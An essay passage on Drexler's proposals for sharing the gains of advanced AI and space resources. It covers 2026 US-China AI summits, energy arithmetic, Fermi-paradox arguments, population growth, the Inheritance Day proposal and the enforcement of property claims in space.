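In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, of which the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one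 to AI. This difference is weak evidence of a change in American thinking, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

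The US and China kept competing during the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

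Heads of government now negotiate about the dangers of advanced AI, so Drexler's claim is out of date on that subject. It still seems right about the rest of his programme, because none of these announcements deals with dividing a vastly larger world economy or replacing offensive forces with defensive ones. Competition with modest cooperation fits the early stage of his late pivot, but it also fits an ordinary rivalry in which both sides want to avoid accidents. An agreed method of verification would be better evidence for the pivot. The rule on human involvement has no such method yet, and outsiders would find compliance hard to check because the same weapon can operate with or without a person's approval.

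## Would the resources of space be used, and by whom?

Drexler's case for sharing requires rivals to expect vast resources, but nobody has to use them all. He argues that people could reach the resources of space, and that this prospect already gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Neither argument shows that anyone will settle other stars and galaxies.

Distant galaxies could affect a bargain on Earth only if someone valued them. Suppose two brothers are quarrelling over a small flat when they learn that they will inherit a hundred houses. They may well stop quarrelling, even if most of the houses then stand empty. But the ninetieth house helps end the quarrel only if one of them wants it or can sell it to somebody who does.

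### What a thousandfold increase needs

Drexler told his London audience that there could be starships for billionaires and orbital spacecraft for the poor, and that people could also repair environmental damage while total wealth grew. For officials who would dismiss this as science fiction, he had a fallback scenario that needs only automation and very cheap solar energy. With enough cheap power, people could produce more, do less harm to their surroundings and take carbon dioxide directly out of the air. As an example of using space resources, he offered asteroid mining, which people had begun to discuss. He said his listeners could work on the policies without believing in anything more exotic.

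The energy figures support the fallback. If energy use grew a thousandfold, to about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, it would equal about 12% of the sunlight reaching Earth but only one twenty-billionth of the Sun's output.

Much of this activity would still have to leave the planet. Solar panels on the ground that were 20% efficient would need 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, slightly more than reaches Earth's surface. If orbiting collectors beamed the power down, using it would release about 39 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Industry in space could avoid both problems. At 30% efficiency, its solar collectors would cover about 50 million square kilometres, an area equal to a third of Earth's land.

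However, the increase in Drexler's model gives no reason by itself to expect settlement beyond the solar system, because energy use could grow a thousandfold four times in succession before it reached the Sun's full output.

### Why a rich civilization might stay at home

The faster the returns to resources diminish, the easier it is to share them and the weaker the motive to find more. For a party whose wants level off, as with the function 1 − 0.5/x, the Sun's output would provide practically everything it could want, and the rest of the universe would add less than one part in ten trillion.

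Logarithmic utility gives a much stronger motive to use the resources of space. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, assuming that no other civilization is in the way. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would add ln(1.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 31 units of utility, and going from one such star to 10²⁰ would add another 46. A patient party with logarithmic utility would therefore gain more from expanding to other stars than from capturing the Sun's full output, although it would have to wait billions of years for much of the gain.

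The absence of any visible alien expansion may be evidence about which kind of motive prevails. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2026, first posted in 2024) addresses why old civilizations, which seem likely to exist, have left no trace. Self-replicating probes that set out from near the centre of the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light could reach all of it in about 500,000 years, a tiny fraction of the universe's 13.8-billion-year age. Vallstrom suggests that societies become more cooperative as they grow richer, while extra resources benefit them less and less, so they may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies.

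Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if benefits grow more slowly than every root of the resources, so logarithmic growth qualifies but square-root growth does not. He supports the link between wealth and cooperation partly with experiments in which people play an ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. As the sum grows, people reject unfair offers less often, but proposers also tend to offer a smaller share. This resembles Drexler's model, where abundance lets the weaker party accept less, but it is poor evidence that wealth makes the stronger party generous.

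Diminishing returns alone cannot explain why a civilization would stay home. Vallstrom thinks a probe might weigh only a couple of grams. If sending one gains its owner a star, anyone who prefers more to less will send it, however little the star adds. The explanation needs a drawback that remains large even for the very rich, such as delay, danger or harm to others. Vallstrom relies mostly on harm, since he expects a cooperative society to want a good reason before it transforms a galaxy.

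Distance may matter just as much, because a settlement thousands of light years away mainly benefits the settlers. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* discusses the possibility that governments would instead have distant resources shipped home.

Vallstrom's explanation must also apply to every civilization, because a single expansive one could have filled the galaxy. He replies that they all face similar evolutionary pressure to cooperate. But the sky would look just as empty if humanity were alone, so it is evidence of restraint only if other civilizations exist. Vallstrom offers his account as a possibility, and it gives only weak support to a forecast that humans will stay near the Sun.

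### Trading near resources for distant ones

Even if most people had no interest in other galaxies, a few people who value each additional galaxy as much as the last could settle them. Forethought expects that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go towards satisfying the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. These could include selfish preferences, such as wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival.

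This difference in wants makes trade possible. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of a utopia, and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. The Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, at most 0.00004% of the reachable total. If each group began with half of everything, the utilitarians could trade their half of the Milky Way for the other group's half of the remaining galaxies. The utilitarians would nearly double their number of stars, and the other group would get all of the only galaxy it cared about.

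*Stratified Utopia* extends this idea to a series of shells around Earth, with familiar human life at the centre and stranger values further out. It gives something like this only about a 5% chance. One risk is that people with modest wants might end up competing for distant galaxies because they told AI systems to make them as much money as possible. Rivalry over status could have the same effect. The essay replies that status depends more on price than on quantity, since nobody shows off wealth today by owning the heaviest possessions. Scarce land on Earth would cost far more than remote stars.

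The trade is harder to arrange early on, when both groups need the same resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. It could outgrow everyone else without attacking them, because the Sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. A linear valuer would also want that energy to launch its expansion. It might agree to leave the Sun to others eventually, but they would again have to trust it to keep a promise after the balance of power had shifted.

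Two linear valuers with different aims would have less to offer each other, because both would want as many galaxies as possible. They could still gain if the same resources served both aims, for example by supporting people who were both blissful and wise. Forethought also worries about extortion. A party that did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who did care handed over resources.

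Distance makes it hard to check whether the other side is keeping its part of a continuing exchange. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds that Andy values, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From far away, a computer running blissful minds probably looks much like one running copies of Earl. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so if Earl asked a question, he would wait about five million years for an answer. Dividing the territory once avoids this problem, provided that neither side later wants the other's part.

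### Population growth

Growing populations could fill space even if every individual had modest wants. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, argues that evolution needs only heritable differences in rates of reproduction. Once a single lineage reproduces exponentially, everyone else has to compete with it for resources, even those with no interest in reproducing. He points out that such growth would exhaust resources even if our descendants captured 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light.

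Population growth could outstrip even the energy available in space within a few thousand years. If the population grew by 1% a year and energy use per person stayed at today's level, demand would reach the Sun's full output in about 3,100 years. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light from the start, and every star they reached was as bright as the Sun, demand would exceed supply after roughly 5,000 years. This is because the number of stars within reach can grow no faster than the cube of the elapsed time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

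Vallstrom thinks such growth is unlikely. He notes that the number of human births peaked in 2012, and that fast reproduction can leave a lineage less fit. Schwitzgebel replies that falling birth rates may be a temporary lull. He also says the competition need not be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. His argument seems right about very long periods, unless some authority limits reproduction. But a shortage thousands of years away would hardly affect a bargain between today's rivals.

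Digital minds could cause the shortage much sooner. If their population doubled every month and each mind used as much energy as a person does now, they would need the Sun's full output in under four years, provided anyone could build the computers that fast. Bostrom and colleagues point out that no state could support an unlimited number of these minds. They suggest requiring anyone who creates one to set aside enough wealth to support it well.

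### Inheritance Day

Drexler recognized the population problem in *Engines of Creation* (1986), long before he gave his talk. In a note to chapter 15, he conceded that universal, unconditional abundance cannot last indefinitely, and asked who should own the resources of space. He considered letting people claim whatever they used first, as homesteaders did, but someone could then release a self-replicating machine to rework, and so claim, every unowned object it could reach. He also considered dividing space equally and redistributing it continually as the population changed. Under that system, even if 99% of people limited their families, the remaining 1% could multiply until they had absorbed nearly everything.

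Drexler's own proposal was to divide the resources of space equally, once, among everyone alive, though he left the exact meaning of "equal division" to lawyers. Each person would own a share permanently, could sell it, and would provide for any descendants out of it. A lineage that doubled every thirty years would still exhaust its share, but it would have no claim on anyone else's.

He called the date of the division Inheritance Day and suggested April 12, 2011, the fiftieth anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight and the thirtieth of the first space shuttle's. He hoped a specific, early proposal would become a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. If someone found a way to multiply human reproduction tenfold before then, the division would apply retroactively from April 12 of the previous year.

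The date passed without any such agreement. Drexler wrote that a treaty had declared space "the common heritage of all mankind", but the legal basis for this was weak. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which uses nearly the same phrase, covers only the solar system, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it.

Inheritance Day fits poorly with the future Drexler described in 2018, in which billionaires remain the richest people. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so each would have received between 140 million and 14 billion stars. Compared with a share that large, the difference between a billionaire's existing fortune and a farmer's would be trivial. The rich could keep their lead only if they owned the machines needed to use the shares, or bought other people's shares cheaply.

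*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a similar outcome in a recent scenario, where wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent rights over galaxies and some people buy up others' holdings. Even the poorest people in the scenario are rich by 2026 standards, so it could count as Paretotopia in Drexler's terms, but the post still calls it unacceptable as a default.

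### Enforcing the claims

In *Re: Land rights*, a message to a mailing list, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2001) raised a practical objection to Inheritance Day. He began with the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that if people can trade freely, resources end up in efficient use whoever owns them at first. Finney joked that, as far as efficiency goes, the Pope might as well divide everything up. But the theorem assumes that owners can enforce their rights. Homesteaders are there to defend what they have, while an owner on Earth may not notice a trespasser on an asteroid. Finney feared that replicators might turn the asteroids into fortresses anyway, leaving the deeds on Earth worthless.

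*Dos Capital* quotes a harsher version from Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal property rights against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Drexler had argued in 1986 that defensive systems, which he called active shields, would protect owners from theft. Inheritance Day therefore depends on the same unbuilt defences as his later argument about rival states.

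Enforcement would be easiest near the Sun. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a forum post, proposes that each of nine billion people own an equal share of the Sun's output. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than one share would rent the excess from other owners, and the state would match them with the owner asking the lowest price. Large solar panels are hard to hide, which partly answers Finney. The post would leave other stars unregulated, partly to encourage settlement, which would make humanity harder to wipe out.

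The rent would be worth very little for a long time. One person's share would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Drexler's entire thousandfold increase would need less than half of one person's share, so billions of owners would compete to rent out sunlight that hardly anyone needed. Collectors, factories and computers would be scarce, and people who owned only sunlight would stay poor. According to the post, the scheme is unlikely to be much use this century.

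It also mentions that somebody might manipulate the market by running a million digital copies of themselves, which would shrink everyone's share if each copy received one. Friedman and Bennett, in *Space development property rights legal considerations*, likewise stress that the owners would have to be counted instantly and that people would disagree about who counts as equal. When governments divided up radio frequencies by country, small countries received a lot of bandwidth that they could sell.

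### Sharing output instead

Bostrom and colleagues propose sharing the proceeds of abundance, which avoids dividing up the stars themselves. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, if it grew a thousandfold, the same payments would take less than 0.4% of it. They argue that everyone should receive something because everyone bears the risk of creating superintelligence, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI.

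Bostrom and colleagues call their minimum standard epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Under this standard, values that a tiny fraction of total resources could satisfy should receive that fraction. They say it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, so long as it gave something. Sharing would then require little sacrifice, but somebody with power still has to care a little. They therefore suggest giving many actors some influence over the future, or making sure that any dominant actor is at least slightly generous.

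A share of output would help poor people much sooner than a share of the Sun, and tax authorities already know how to collect it. But it would leave open who owned the galaxies, and an annual payment is easier to stop than a title is to take from an owner who can defend it.

It is also unclear when to settle ownership. Drexler wanted people to hear a specific proposal as soon as possible so that they could coordinate on it, but he proposed waiting 25 years to divide the resources. Forethought would rather delay claims because nobody yet knows how best to allocate space. It suggests restrictions that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could combine the two approaches by banning large claims now and setting a future date for deciding the shares. But the claimants might become richer and harder to satisfy the longer governments waited.
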